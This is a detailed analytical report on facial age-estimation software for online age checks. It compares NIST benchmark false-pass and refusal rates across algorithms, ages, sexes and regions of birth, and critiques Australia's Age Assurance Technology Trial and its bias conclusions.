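Looking at each year of age separately is a more useful way to judge an algorithm for a limit of 18. The table gives the percentage of people of each true age whom each of four algorithms placed at 25 or over in August 2025. The four are those with the lowest and highest rates for 17-year-olds, the one in the middle of the 33 (ondato-001), and regula-000. Because the rates differ by sex and region of birth, each figure is an average that gives equal weight to both sexes and to six regions.

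| Algorithm | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idemia-002 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| regula-000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ondato-001 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 24.8 |
| hzailu-001 | 24.6 | 33.6 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 71.7 |

Passes are false up to age 17 and correct from 18. Pass rates rise smoothly through the eighteenth birthday because faces don't visibly change that day. Across all 33 algorithms, the biggest rise between 17 and 18 was eight percentage points. Software that rarely passes 17-year-olds therefore also rarely passes 18-year-olds. With regula-000 and a challenge age of 25, about 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds would need a fallback check.

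The algorithm hzailu-001 passes more young adults, including 59% of 18-year-olds. It does so only because it overestimates nearly everyone's age, and it also passes a quarter of 14-year-olds.

The gap between the top and bottom rows is perhaps the most important result for anyone writing or enforcing rules. At the standard challenge age of 25, one site could let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds and another 52.2%, depending on the software. Only eight of the 33 algorithms kept the rate below 5%. Regulators can therefore tell little about a site's protection from its challenge age unless they also know the name and version of its software.

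Hanaoka and colleagues also calculate the challenge age that each algorithm needs to reach a chosen false-pass rate. To hold false passes among 17-year-olds to 5%, idemia-002 and regula-000 need a challenge age of 23, ondato-001 needs 26 and hzailu-001 needs 32. To hold them to 1%, idemia-002 and regula-000 need 26, ondato-001 needs 29 and hzailu-001 needs 36. No algorithm reached 1% at 25. If a 5% rate were acceptable, an operator with one of the best algorithms could spare its 23- and 24-year-old customers a document check and still stop more 17-year-olds than it would with most other algorithms at 25.

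### Ages 13 to 16

Ages are easiest to estimate for small children. In NIST's first round, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by an average of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Errors for teenagers fall in between, and the age limits that matter, 13, 16 and 18, are only a few years apart.

NIST reports results for ages 13 to 16 as a separate category, which it calls "child online safety". In the first round, the mean absolute error (MAE) for this group ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years. By October 2024 the British company Yoti had lowered the best figure to 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

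The same Yoti algorithm had the highest "true positive rate" for the group, at 57%. This appears to be the share of 13- to 16-year-olds whose estimated age was also between 13 and 16. If so, the best software of late 2024 put 43% of these teenagers outside the band, even though its average error was less than two years. The band covers only four years, so a two-year error can put a 15-year-old above it or a 14-year-old below it. Yoti's false-positive rate for children aged 8 to 12 was 8.3%, which would mean that about one in twelve of them were estimated to be teenagers.

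For a limit of 16, the challenge ages that Hanaoka and colleagues calculated are more informative than the MAE. To keep false passes among 15-year-olds to 5%, regula-000 needs a challenge age of 21. At that setting it passes no more than about 10% of 16-year-olds, so roughly nine in ten of them would need a fallback check even though they are old enough to enter. To keep false passes to 1%, it needs a challenge age of 24, at which it passes no more than 5% of 16-year-olds.

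These figures come from one of the strongest algorithms in the August 2025 edition, tested on well-lit photographs, and they support the theoretical argument that a buffer works badly at 16.

### Estimates that move when the person does not

Much of the error has little to do with age. NIST bought 1,991 of Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits to see how estimates vary for one man. He took them in the same two-handed pose and used one model of camera from 2009 to 2015, so little changed from day to day except his hair, his clothes and the light. An algorithm's estimate still changed by an average of one to three years from one photograph to the next.

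The algorithm whose estimates changed least, by just under a year, was also the least accurate of the 33 on these photographs. Its estimates of Kalina's age were off by an average of 10.8 years, compared with three years for the most accurate algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why the software gets his age so wrong. He may look old for his age, or the software may be using something in the picture other than his face.

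Glasses also affect age estimates. In the 60-second phone video of one of the NIST authors, estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses than after he took them off. He is only one middle-aged man, so the video can't show how glasses would affect estimates for a 16-year-old. A larger comparison used border photographs of the same travellers with and without glasses, and four of the first six algorithms made bigger errors when the glasses were on. Those errors went in both directions, so a teenager can't rely on glasses to raise the estimate.

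Image quality has a larger effect, and the size of that effect varies greatly between algorithms. The border photographs show how the software performs with a cheap webcam, poor light and a turned head. With a challenge age of 25, regula-000 let through 0.3% of boys aged 14 to 17 on the immigration-office photographs and 1.1% on the border ones. For jumio-000, the rate rose from 2.1% to 22.9%. Most algorithms let through more girls than boys on both sets of photographs.

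Two algorithms that perform almost equally on good photographs can differ widely on worse ones. On the office photographs, innovatrics-000 and yoti-003 let through 0.7% and 0.8%, but on the border photographs they let through 1.7% and 7.7%. A few algorithms did slightly better on the border photographs. The border results are probably more relevant to an operator whose users sit at laptops in dim bedrooms.

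It is hard to say which set of photographs a home selfie resembles more. A modern phone records far more detail than the border images, which are 240 by 300 pixels, and an app can tell the user to face the camera. But at the border, an immigration officer pointed the webcam at a traveller who was trying to cooperate. NIST began to examine resolution separately in January 2026, when it started to show MAE by the number of pixels between a person's pupils, as Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported.

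Algorithms usually return an age even when the image is poor. Nearly all of the 33 returned one for more than 99% of the border photographs, and Hanaoka and colleagues point out that a neural network will produce an output for any grid of pixels, whatever it depicts. Unless the developer adds a filter for bad images, the operator receives an estimate that looks as trustworthy as any other.

### Software that answers only yes or no

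Besides an age estimator, developers can submit to NIST a second function that returns yes or no for a given age limit. NIST has found no evidence so far that such a function can outperform an ordinary estimator. It might be expected to, because a program trained only to separate people above 25 from people below it doesn't have to distinguish a 31-year-old from a 34-year-old.

Most developers haven't really tried, and their two functions gave almost identical false-pass rates. In three cases the yes/no function appeared to do much better. For boys aged 14 to 17, the rate for unissey-001 fell from 10.7% to 6.1%. This is because Unissey's function passes people whose estimate is above 25, while NIST's rule passes those at 25 or above. The software estimates age in whole years, so its real challenge age was 26. The other two algorithms, hzailu-001 and viante-000, also work in whole years, so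 this probably explains their improvement too.

With software of this kind, a regulator or operator that writes "over 25" in one document and "25 or over" in another could unintentionally change the number of children who get through by almost half.

### What the benchmark leaves out

NIST tests only one step of an age check, estimating age from a face. Its evaluation excludes liveness tests, the detection of masks and other attacks, and fallback checks. The published rates therefore don't include children who fool the camera or borrow a document, or measure how many refused adults eventually get in.

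As far as anyone knows, the people in the photographs were not trying to look older. Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effect of disguises or cosmetics, and they did not test live sessions, in which a person can see the result and try again. If a 17-year-old had a 2.4% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be 11%. The true figure is probably lower, because part of the error stays the same at each attempt, but a site that allows unlimited attempts should still expect a higher false-pass rate than NIST's.

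The benchmark could overstate errors because it omits some steps an app can take. An app can reject a blurred picture and ask for another, or reduce noise by averaging the estimates over several frames of video. NIST also allows developers to submit a function that uses an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age. That could correct for a face that always looks older than it is, but a website has no such photograph of an anonymous visitor.

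The algorithms NIST tests are prototypes and may differ from the products that suppliers sell. An operator that wants to rely on a NIST result would need to confirm that it is running the same version, on images of similar quality, with the same challenge age.

NIST does not certify the software it tests. It sets no minimum accuracy and recommends no challenge age, on the grounds that the acceptable level of error differs between uses and jurisdictions.

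## Benchmarks by sex, birthplace and skin tone

An average false-pass rate can hide large differences between groups of children. With regula-000 and a challenge age of 25, NIST's average for 17-year-olds in August 2025 was 2.4%, but the rate was 7% for girls born in East Africa and 0.0% for boys born in Eastern Europe. With innovatrics-001, from the Slovak company Innovatrics, the rates for those two groups were 17% and 0.0%. Girls born in West Africa had even higher rates, 9% with regula-000 and 22% with innovatrics-001.

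Hanaoka and colleagues divide the people in the immigration-office photographs into 12 groups, by sex and six regions of birth. For half of those groups, the table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds whom six of the 33 algorithms estimated to be 25 or over.

| Algorithm | Girls, West Africa | Girls, East Africa | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Africa | Boys, Eastern Europe |
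| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idemia-002 | 7 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| regula-000 | 9 ± 3 | 7 ± 2 | 2 ± 1 | 3 ± 2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 |
| innovatrics-001 | 22 ± 4 | 17 ± 4 | 2 ± 1 | 6 ± 2 | 2 ± 1 | 0.0 |
| dermalog-002 | 14 ± 3 | 11 ± 3 | 31 ± 5 | 5 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 6 ± 2 |
| neurotechnology-000 | 64 ± 5 | 39 ± 5 | 12 ± 3 | 84 ± 4 | 76 ± 4 | 6 ± 2 |
| neurotechnology-001 | 9 ± 3 | 8 ± 3 | 14 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 12 ± 3 | 6 ± 2 |

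To get the margins, NIST redrew each set of photographs at random 1,000 times and took the range that covered 95% of the results. The margins are fairly wide because each group has only 316 to 1,563 images of 17-year-olds. The margin of zero that NIST prints beside each 0.0 is misleading, because if nobody in a group passes, nobody passes in any redraw, however small the group is. With 316 images and no false passes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%. An error of that size is far too small to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

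Most algorithms show a similar pattern. Averaged over the six regions, 29 of the 33 let through a higher share of girls than boys. In 25 algorithms, girls born in West Africa had the highest rate, and in a partly different set of 25, boys born in Eastern Europe had the lowest.

The exceptions suggest that the pattern comes more from the software than from the faces. Dermalog's January 2025 algorithm let through about twice as many girls from Eastern Europe as from West Africa. The French algorithm unissey-001 let through similar shares of girls (21%) and boys (17%). Neurotechnology's first algorithm, from October 2023, passed 84% of boys born in West Africa. Its second, submitted nine months later, passed 10%, although the rate for boys born in East Asia hardly changed (36%, then 37%).

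Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) describes the company's software as accurate across gender and skin tone. In the NIST test, the algorithm Yoti submitted in the same month let through 11% of girls and 2% of boys, averaged over the six regions. Yoti's claim may be fair for average error, but it doesn't hold for false passes at 25.

Newer algorithms have smaller average errors for some of the worst-served groups. In February 2026, an algorithm from the US company ROC had the lowest MAE yet for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, Innovatrics brought its MAE for East Africans of both sexes below 3.5 years, and the German company Cognitec cut its MAE for East African women, Biometric Update reported. These averages don't show how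 many 17-year-olds in each group still pass a check with a threshold of 25.

### Why NIST uses birthplace

NIST could have sorted the photographs by skin tone instead. Hanaoka and colleagues object mainly to the Fitzpatrick scale, which AI researchers often use for this purpose. The scale originally described how easily a person's skin burns in the sun, and it measures pigmentation poorly. Doctors were meant to assign the types by examining the patient, whereas skin colour in a photograph depends on the light, the camera and the screen. The most important objection is that software can pick up many other features from a face, and cheekbones, eyelids, lips and the shape of the jaw could affect an estimate too.

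Birthplace is a rough substitute for ethnicity. In NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card for one algorithm, South Asia runs from Afghanistan to Myanmar, and West Africa covers eight countries, including Senegal and Nigeria. A gap between two regions can't show which facial feature caused it, or whether faces caused it at all. Recorded birth dates may be less reliable in countries where many births go unregistered, so some of the "17-year-olds" may be older. But unreliable dates would probably affect both sexes, and innovatrics-001 passed 22% of girls from West Africa but only 6% of boys.

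### How a small bias becomes a large gap

Suppose the age estimates for 17-year-olds in one group average exactly 17 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds fall between 14 and 20. In a second group every estimate is one year higher, and in a third every estimate is two years higher. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds in each group who would pass.

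| Challenge age | No bias | One year too high | Two years too high | Ratio, two years to none | Difference, two years to none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 37 | 50 | 63 | 1.7 | 26 points |
| 22 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 16 | 3.3 | 11 points |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.9 points |
| 28 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 11 | 0.1 points |

At a challenge age of 25, an upward bias of two years in the age estimates multiplies false passes by six. Few underage people get estimates that high, so a small upward shift lets through several times as many.

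Two groups with the same average estimate can still get unequal protection if one group's estimates vary more. If estimates for a group's 17-year-olds average 17 but have a standard deviation of four years instead of three, 2.3% of them pass a threshold of 25, the same share as with a two-year upward bias and a standard deviation of three.

As the challenge age rises, the ratio between the groups' pass rates grows while the difference in percentage points shrinks. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found the growing ratio in NIST's April 2026 data on Cognitec's software. At a challenge age of 18, more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa passed as adults, compared with less than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. At 24, those born in West Africa were more than ten times as likely to pass.

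Lighthouse Reports presents the growing disparity as a drawback of a higher challenge age. But a West African 16-year-old is still less likely to pass the check when the challenge age is 24 than when it is 18, so the disparity is a weak reason to keep the challenge age low. It does suggest that a buffer protects some groups less than others.

### Who is harmed by each kind of bias

When software overestimates a group's ages, more of its children get through unprotected, but fewer of its adults have to prove their age. Underestimating their ages has the opposite effects. In the bell-curve example, a check with a challenge age of 25 refuses 25% of 27-year-olds if the estimates are unbiased, 9% if they are two years too high, and 50% if they are two years too low.

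Rates of false refusal and false acceptance often both differ by sex. Biometric Update reported that in May 2026, Entrust's Onfido algorithm had a false-refusal rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. Software that gives women higher age estimates than men of the same age would be expected to produce this gap, and would also tend to let through more girls than boys.

MAE doesn't show this, because two groups can have the same MAE when one has too many false passes and the other too many false refusals. In 2023, before NIST published its first results, the campaign groups Human Rights Watch and 5Rights Foundation asked it to report whether age estimates were too high or too low on average. NIST's report now includes this average signed error for each sex and region.

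### Ratios, differences and the Gini coefficient

NIST sums up the inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income. For M groups with error rates x₁ to x_M and an average rate of μ, the formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2 · M · (M − 1) · μ).

The numerator adds up the differences in rate between all pairs of groups, and the denominator scales the total by the average rate. G is 0 if every group has the same rate and 1 if all the errors fall on a single group.

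A low Gini can be misleading for false passes, although NIST says that lower values are better. The Gini divides by the average rate, so software that fails every group about equally gets a low value even if it fails often. Among the 33 algorithms, hzailu-001 has the lowest Gini for 17-year-olds across all 12 groups, at 0.13, but it lets through between 34% and 68% of each group. Regula-000 has a Gini of 0.59, but lets through at most 9% of any group.

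A ratio has the same weakness. With regula-000, 9% of girls born in West Africa pass, compared with 0.2% of boys born in East Asia. The girls are about 45 times as likely to pass, but the difference is only about 9 percentage points. With hzailu-001 the rates are 61% and 34%, a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 27 points. A regulator would prefer hzailu-001 if it judged by ratios and regula-000 if it judged by differences.

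Ratios are also unstable when one of the rates is close to zero. The 0.2% is about three of 1,563 photographs, so one more false pass would lower the ratio to about 35 and one fewer would raise it to about 70.

For a rule meant to protect children, the highest false-pass rate in any group is probably more useful than any of these measures, because an operator can't lower it by letting through more children from the other groups. That rate is 7% for idemia-002, 9% for regula-000, 22% for innovatrics-001 and 68% for hzailu-001.

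### Audits outside NIST

The largest recent academic test covers sex but not ethnicity. Athar and colleagues tested their Aadhaar software on photographs of 192,096 people, split almost equally between men and women. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, and the gap was widest between the ages of 15 and 20. These averages don't show whether the software overestimated or underestimated girls' ages.

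A UK government test found differences by sex and region in the same direction as NIST's. An internal Home Office report from April 2025, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, describes tests of seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. The best supplier's software estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for men from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years.

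These benchmarks provide almost no evidence about transgender people. The Aadhaar test included only 26, so even with no errors among them, the true error rate could still be about 11%. NIST reports no separate error rates for transgender people.

NIST also doesn't report rates for disabled people. Lueks and colleagues mention facial deformities as a possible source of bias. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a commentary on disability, argues that the fallback check may fail the same people as the face check. Somebody who can't hold a phone steady for a selfie may not manage a liveness check either, and a person with an intellectual disability may be unable to upload an identity document alone. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

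### Possible causes

Hanaoka and colleagues expect software to do worse on groups that are underrepresented in its training data, and they note that developers usually train on their own collections. That would explain why the pattern of errors across groups varies so much between suppliers, but NIST can't confirm it from a black-box test.

Scarce data could raise teenagers' estimates in particular, because regression to the mean is probably stronger for faces that the software has rarely seen. Christopher Gaul, a researcher at Cognitec, also describes regression to the mean in Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*. The results of one Cognitec algorithm, cognitec-000, fit this explanation. Of the 12 groups in NIST's data, it overestimated girls born in West Africa the most at ages 14 to 17, but gave women in their early forties who were born there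 the lowest estimates relative to their true age.

More training photographs may not be enough, however. In *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025), errors were smallest at ages 15 to 24, although some older age groups had about as many training photographs. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) offers support for balancing the data, but only indirectly, because it tested gender classification rather than age estimation. Software trained on a balanced set correctly classified 63.2% of women in their sixties, up from 57.9%, with little loss of overall accuracy.

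Suppliers may also struggle to get the photographs they need. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) focuses on facial age estimation because the evidence of data problems is clearest there. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the study concludes that the market on its own is unlikely to solve the shortage of representative data.

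Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that the causes of bias are complex and often involve image quality. NIST's data on Cognitec's software partly support this. Among 16-year-olds, boys were more likely than girls to pass as adults on webcam photographs from the border, but the reverse was true on the better office photographs. The regional gaps are large on the office photographs too, so poor photographs can't be their main cause, although one lighting set-up may not suit all skin tones equally well.

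An app that used a biased measure of image quality to reject bad photographs would turn away some groups more often than others before estimating their age. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested every measure in an international standard for differences by age, gender and skin tone, and identified some that need correcting.

*Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (2020) cites research suggesting that men's faces age more slowly than women's, so girls may look older than boys of the same age. But software trained on enough girls' faces should be able to learn what a 17-year-old girl looks like, so a real difference in ageing needn't cause errors. Neurotechnology's algorithms overestimated the ages of more boys than girls, which shows that the opposite pattern, though usual, isn't inevitable.

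**Cosmetics.** Athar and colleagues suggest that make-up and styling may explain the larger errors for women. *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (2020) offers a similar explanation for celebrities, and its method for removing bias did not close the gap. In that study the gap grew with age, whereas in India it was widest among teenagers. Make-up could explain both results if it makes girls look older and older women look younger, but this is a guess. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that cosmetics changed the software's answer more often for women than for men, and by different amounts for different racial groups.

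### Would a different challenge age for each group help?

In the bell-curve example, the software overestimates one group's ages by two years. Raising that group's challenge age from 25 to 27 exactly cancels the bias for both children and adults.

It works less well if the group's estimates are more spread out. With a standard deviation of four years, the challenge age would have to be 27.7 to reduce false passes among 17-year-olds to the other group's 0.38%. The check would then refuse 57% of the group's 27-year-olds, compared with 25% in the other group.

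The operator would also need to know which group each user belongs to. If it asked, a 17-year-old could choose the answer that gave the lowest challenge age, and the check would again depend on self-declaration. If it used software to guess, it would add another source of error. Research at the University of Colorado Boulder, reported by SciTechDaily, found that such software misclassified the gender of transgender people more than a third of the time and could not classify non-binary people at all. Some transgender users would have good reason not to answer if asked. Tech Policy Press' *Age verification is locking trans people out of the internet* points out that many of the US states passing age-verification laws also target transgender students.

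Under discrimination law, unequal errors may also be easier to defend than different challenge ages set to correct them. POST notes that Britain's Equality Act 2010 may apply if age estimation performs less well for certain groups. If an operator uses a single challenge age, the claim would probably be one of indirect discrimination, which the operator can defend by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to protect children. A higher challenge age for women or for people of African origin would probably be direct discrimination, and for sex and race the Act generally allows no such defence.

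Privacy law makes it even harder to set thresholds by ethnicity. POST says facial age estimation generally falls outside the UK's "special category" of biometric data because it doesn't identify anyone. But data revealing a person's ethnic origin is special category data even if it doesn't identify them. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race.

The legal status of ordinary age estimation is less settled in the EU. *Position* (2026) contrasts the EU data protection board's 2019 guidelines, which exempt systems that classify people without creating identity templates, with broader guidelines from 2022. In its experiments, age estimators fell about a hundredfold short of the accuracy that regulators require for identifying people. That result helps suppliers who estimate only age, but not an operator that also wants to record ethnicity. Lueks and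 colleagues already worry that age-check laws will encourage biometric analysis or even require it.

An operator can reduce the gap by choosing software with a low false-pass rate in its worst group, without knowing its users' sex or origin. Switching from innovatrics-001 to idemia-002 at a challenge age of 25 would cut the highest false-pass rate for any group of 17-year-olds from 22% to 7%. By NIST's measure, the share of adults refused would rise from 12.1% to 14.0%.

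## Trials with live participants and suppliers' own tests

NIST tests prototype software on stored photographs, so its results don't show how well finished products work when people use them. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial is the largest public attempt to measure this. It ran in 2024 and 2025, while the government was preparing to bar under-16s from having social media accounts, and assessed more than 60 products from 48 suppliers.

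### Who took part and what the trial measured

The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a UK-based body that certifies age checks, ran the trial with the testing company KJR, according to Biometric Update's *Australia releases age assurance technology trial final report*. Thirteen suppliers entered age-estimation products. Most analysed faces, and one classified hand movements.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B Methodology & Ethics* (2025) describes school tests with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants at 11 schools in five states and territories. After a briefing, the students opened a test website, entered their demographic details and completed an age check on their own. In the public tests, which the trial called "mystery shopping", people tried a product as ordinary users would and rated it for ease, speed and privacy. In a laboratory test,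 a program sent stored photographs to each supplier's software and recorded its age estimates. The photographs were more than 1,100 selfies of people aged 14 to 23, plus images from the school tests.

The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group that wants the trial's report retracted, counted 23,040 laboratory tests of stored photographs in the published data, 4,728 school tests and 746 public ones, so live participants account for only 19% of the data. Most of them were cooperating, and cooperative tests overstate how accurate the software is against people who try to pass as older.

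The trial also covered age inference, which the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* defines as working out a likely age from behaviour, context or metadata. The report concludes that inference can be effective and ethical. Tests on photographs can't measure how often inference gets an age wrong. Meta and Snap contributed documents and interviews, but the trial misdescribed Snap's system, which uses behavioural rather than biometric information, according to an erratum on the web page for the trial's *Part A*.

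### Errors near 16 and 18

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives error rates by true age for an age limit of 16. The tests used no buffer, so anyone estimated to be 16 or older passed.

| True age | Tests | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% passed |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% passed |
| 15 | 374 | 73% passed |
| 16 | 770 | 14% refused |
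| 17 | 901 | 9% refused |
| 18 | 1,987 | 2% refused |

A quarter of the tests on children under 13 also ended in a pass. The text beside the table gives lower refusal rates for 16- and 17-year-olds (8.5% and 2.6%) and doesn't explain the difference.

Part D reports that, for a limit of 18, most systems had a "true positive rate" of at least 92% when the estimated age was 19 or more. This probably means that at least 92% of people with such an estimate were adults. If so, the figure depends heavily on the mix of ages tested, and the tests included about four times as many adults as 16- and 17-year-olds.

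The Age Assurance Technology Trial's reports on individual suppliers are more useful. The table shows laboratory results, again without a buffer, from *Persona* (2025), *VerifyMy* (2025), *RigrAI* (2025) and the *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025), which covers Yoti.

| Supplier | 15-year-olds who passed at 16 | 16-year-olds refused at 16 | 17-year-olds who passed at 18 | 18-year-olds refused at 18 |
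| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoti | 57% of 68 | 20% of 133 | 27% of 129 | 53% of 308 |
| Persona | 61% of 72 | 18% of 135 | 53% of 167 | 26% of 360 |
| Rigr AI | 9% of 79 | 76% of 153 | 1% of 171 | 94% of 372 |
| VerifyMy | 11% of 85 | 79% of 163 | 6% of 180 | 82% of 375 |

Rigr AI and VerifyMy let through far fewer children because their software underestimates age, not because it is better at telling ages apart. With a limit of 16, Rigr AI refused 59% of 19-year-olds and VerifyMy refused 85%. Underestimating young adults this much has the same effect as a large buffer, even if the operator never sets one.

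These results also help to explain the averages in Part D, which cover only six suppliers. ACCS left out two others for "consistent poor performance", and they seem to be the ones that let the fewest children through. One appears to be Rigr AI, because at every age from 13 to 18 the table for a limit of 13 includes more tests than the table for a limit of 16, and the difference is exactly the number of photographs in Rigr AI's laboratory test. The other is probably VerifyMy, because it refused about 306 people aged 19 in the laboratory, while the table's rates imply only about 131 such refusals for all six suppliers combined. Including both would lower the share of 15-year-olds who passed from 73% to 54%, and raise the share of 16-year-olds refused from 14% to 32%.

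Part D attributes most of its samples to the school tests, but the matching numbers show that Rigr AI's samples came entirely from the laboratory, and the other suppliers' probably did too.

The school results are similar where the samples are large enough to compare. With a limit of 16, Yoti let through 56% of 39 children aged 15, and Rigr AI let through 9% of 53. VerifyMy's school and laboratory results come from different models. The school test used a model that the company has since retired, which let through 60% of 72 children aged 14. The laboratory test used a new model, supplied in July 2025, which let through 6% of 306. The trial therefore has no school results for the model that VerifyMy put into production.

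ACCS would object to judging any of these products without a buffer. Part D calls it "a fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an age limit with no margin of error. That is reasonable, and the tests at 18 show what a two-year buffer would do for a limit of 16. Yoti would let through 4% of 15-year-olds instead of 57%, but refuse 84% of 16-year-olds instead of 20%. Persona would let through 10% of 15-year-olds and refuse 66% of 16-year-olds. Theory and NIST's tests on photographs predict the same problem for a buffer at 16.

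Part D recommends a threshold of at least 19 for a limit of 16, but it derives this from the wrong numbers. The figure of 19 is the true age at which more than 95% of people pass a threshold of 16. That doesn't show how many 15-year-olds would pass a threshold of 19, or how many 16-year-olds would fail it.

### The 20% test for bias

The Age Assurance Technology Trial concluded that differences between racial groups stayed within "recognised tolerances". The evidence in Part D comes from the laboratory photographs, which software sorted by skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 2.55 years for the two lightest skin types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The error for the darkest types was therefore 11% above the average of the three groups. ACCS found no "significant evidence" of disparity because no group's error was more than 20% worse.

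ACCS took this threshold from the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to look for discrimination in hiring. They suspect discrimination if the share of applicants an employer accepts from one group is less than four-fifths of the share it accepts from the most successful group. ACCS had considered a 1% limit in an engineering standard for online age checks, but found the wording too unclear to apply.

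The rule doesn't work well for the size of errors, because a low error ratio is good for users, unlike a low acceptance ratio for job applicants. Part D treats a ratio below 0.80 as a fairness concern, which would flag the group whose ages the software estimates most accurately. Its upper bound of 1.25 allows a group's average error to be 25% above the mean.

The larger problem is the use of mean absolute error (MAE), which doesn't show how many children pass the check. The supplier reports give the share of under-16s who were wrongly accepted as 16 or over in laboratory tests, broken down by skin type.

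| Supplier | Lightest skin | Middle | Darkest skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoti | 21% | 21% | 37% |
| Persona | 22% | 21% | 43% |
| Rigr AI | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| VerifyMy | 2% | 7% | 3% |

Yoti and Persona fail the four-fifths rule if it applies to the share of children whom the software correctly stopped. Yoti stopped 79% of under-16s with the lightest skin and 63% of those with the darkest, a ratio just below 0.80. Persona's ratio is 0.73. The supplier reports rate bias as "High" when a false-pass rate is more than four percentage points from the average, and the gaps here are 15 points for Yoti and 19 for Persona.

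Yoti's percentages imply that 33 of 89 under-16s with the darkest skin passed, compared with 84 of 403 with the lightest. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A difference in age doesn't seem to explain it either, because under-13s made up about 30% of both groups.

The evaluators declined to call Yoti's software biased because the pattern changes with the age limit. At a limit of 13, it let through 68% of children under 13 with the darkest skin and 84% of those with the lightest. But Australian social media services have to enforce a limit of 16.

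Part D suggests that a study of false passes by skin tone "may be warranted", although the supplier reports already contained one. The 20% test supports the claim that average errors were of similar size across skin tones, but not the broader conclusion that the software treats the groups alike.

### Indigenous and South-East Asian participants

The Guardian reanalysed the trial's data and found that age estimation was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background, as Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reported. ACCS had published accuracy by skin tone but not by ethnic background, although its public data files recorded both.

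Tony Allen, the trial's director, told Biometric Update that his team had helped the Guardian's journalists understand the data and that he welcomed their analysis. He explained the omission by saying that the trial "did not report on every aspect of what could be derived from the data", but in his reply he did not defend the conclusion. A spokesperson for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, said the tools need continued retraining, especially for ages 13 to 15 and for the range of ethnicities in Australia.

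The Age Assurance Technology Trial lists "no substantial difference in the outcomes" for Indigenous Australians among its key findings, but Part D reports that the samples in its subgroup tests were inadequate, which means they were too small to rule out a difference.

The Free Speech Union of Australia tried to measure the gap. It extracted 220 laboratory tests of First Nations people with the two darkest skin types, and found that 59.5% of the tests on under-16s wrongly passed them as 16 or over. Yoti passed 48% of these under-16s, compared with 23% of all under-16s in its laboratory test. However, ACCS sent each photograph to many suppliers, so the 220 tests may represent only 20 or 30 photographs. In live tests, Yoti passed 34.6% of First Nations under-16s, not far above the 28% for all under-16s in its school test. These results justify a larger test, but they don't establish the size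 of the gap.

### Who criticised the trial, and why

ACCS sells certification, and the trial concluded that existing standards are a strong basis for certifying suppliers. Allen also wrote the main international standard behind the trial, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS’s Tony Allen breaks down Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial*. The supplier reports include a disclaimer that readers should not rely on the results and should ask suppliers for an independent assessment, the service ACCS offers.

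That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone altered a result. The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS) holds an accreditation that requires impartiality, and it published the data that its critics now use. Its arrangement with suppliers is harder to defend. ACCS says it published each supplier's report only after the supplier had agreed with the findings. Letting a company correct factual mistakes is normal, but requiring its agreement comes close to giving it a veto. Even so, ACCS published some unwelcome findings. Persona rated its product at 9, the top of a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but the report puts it at 8.

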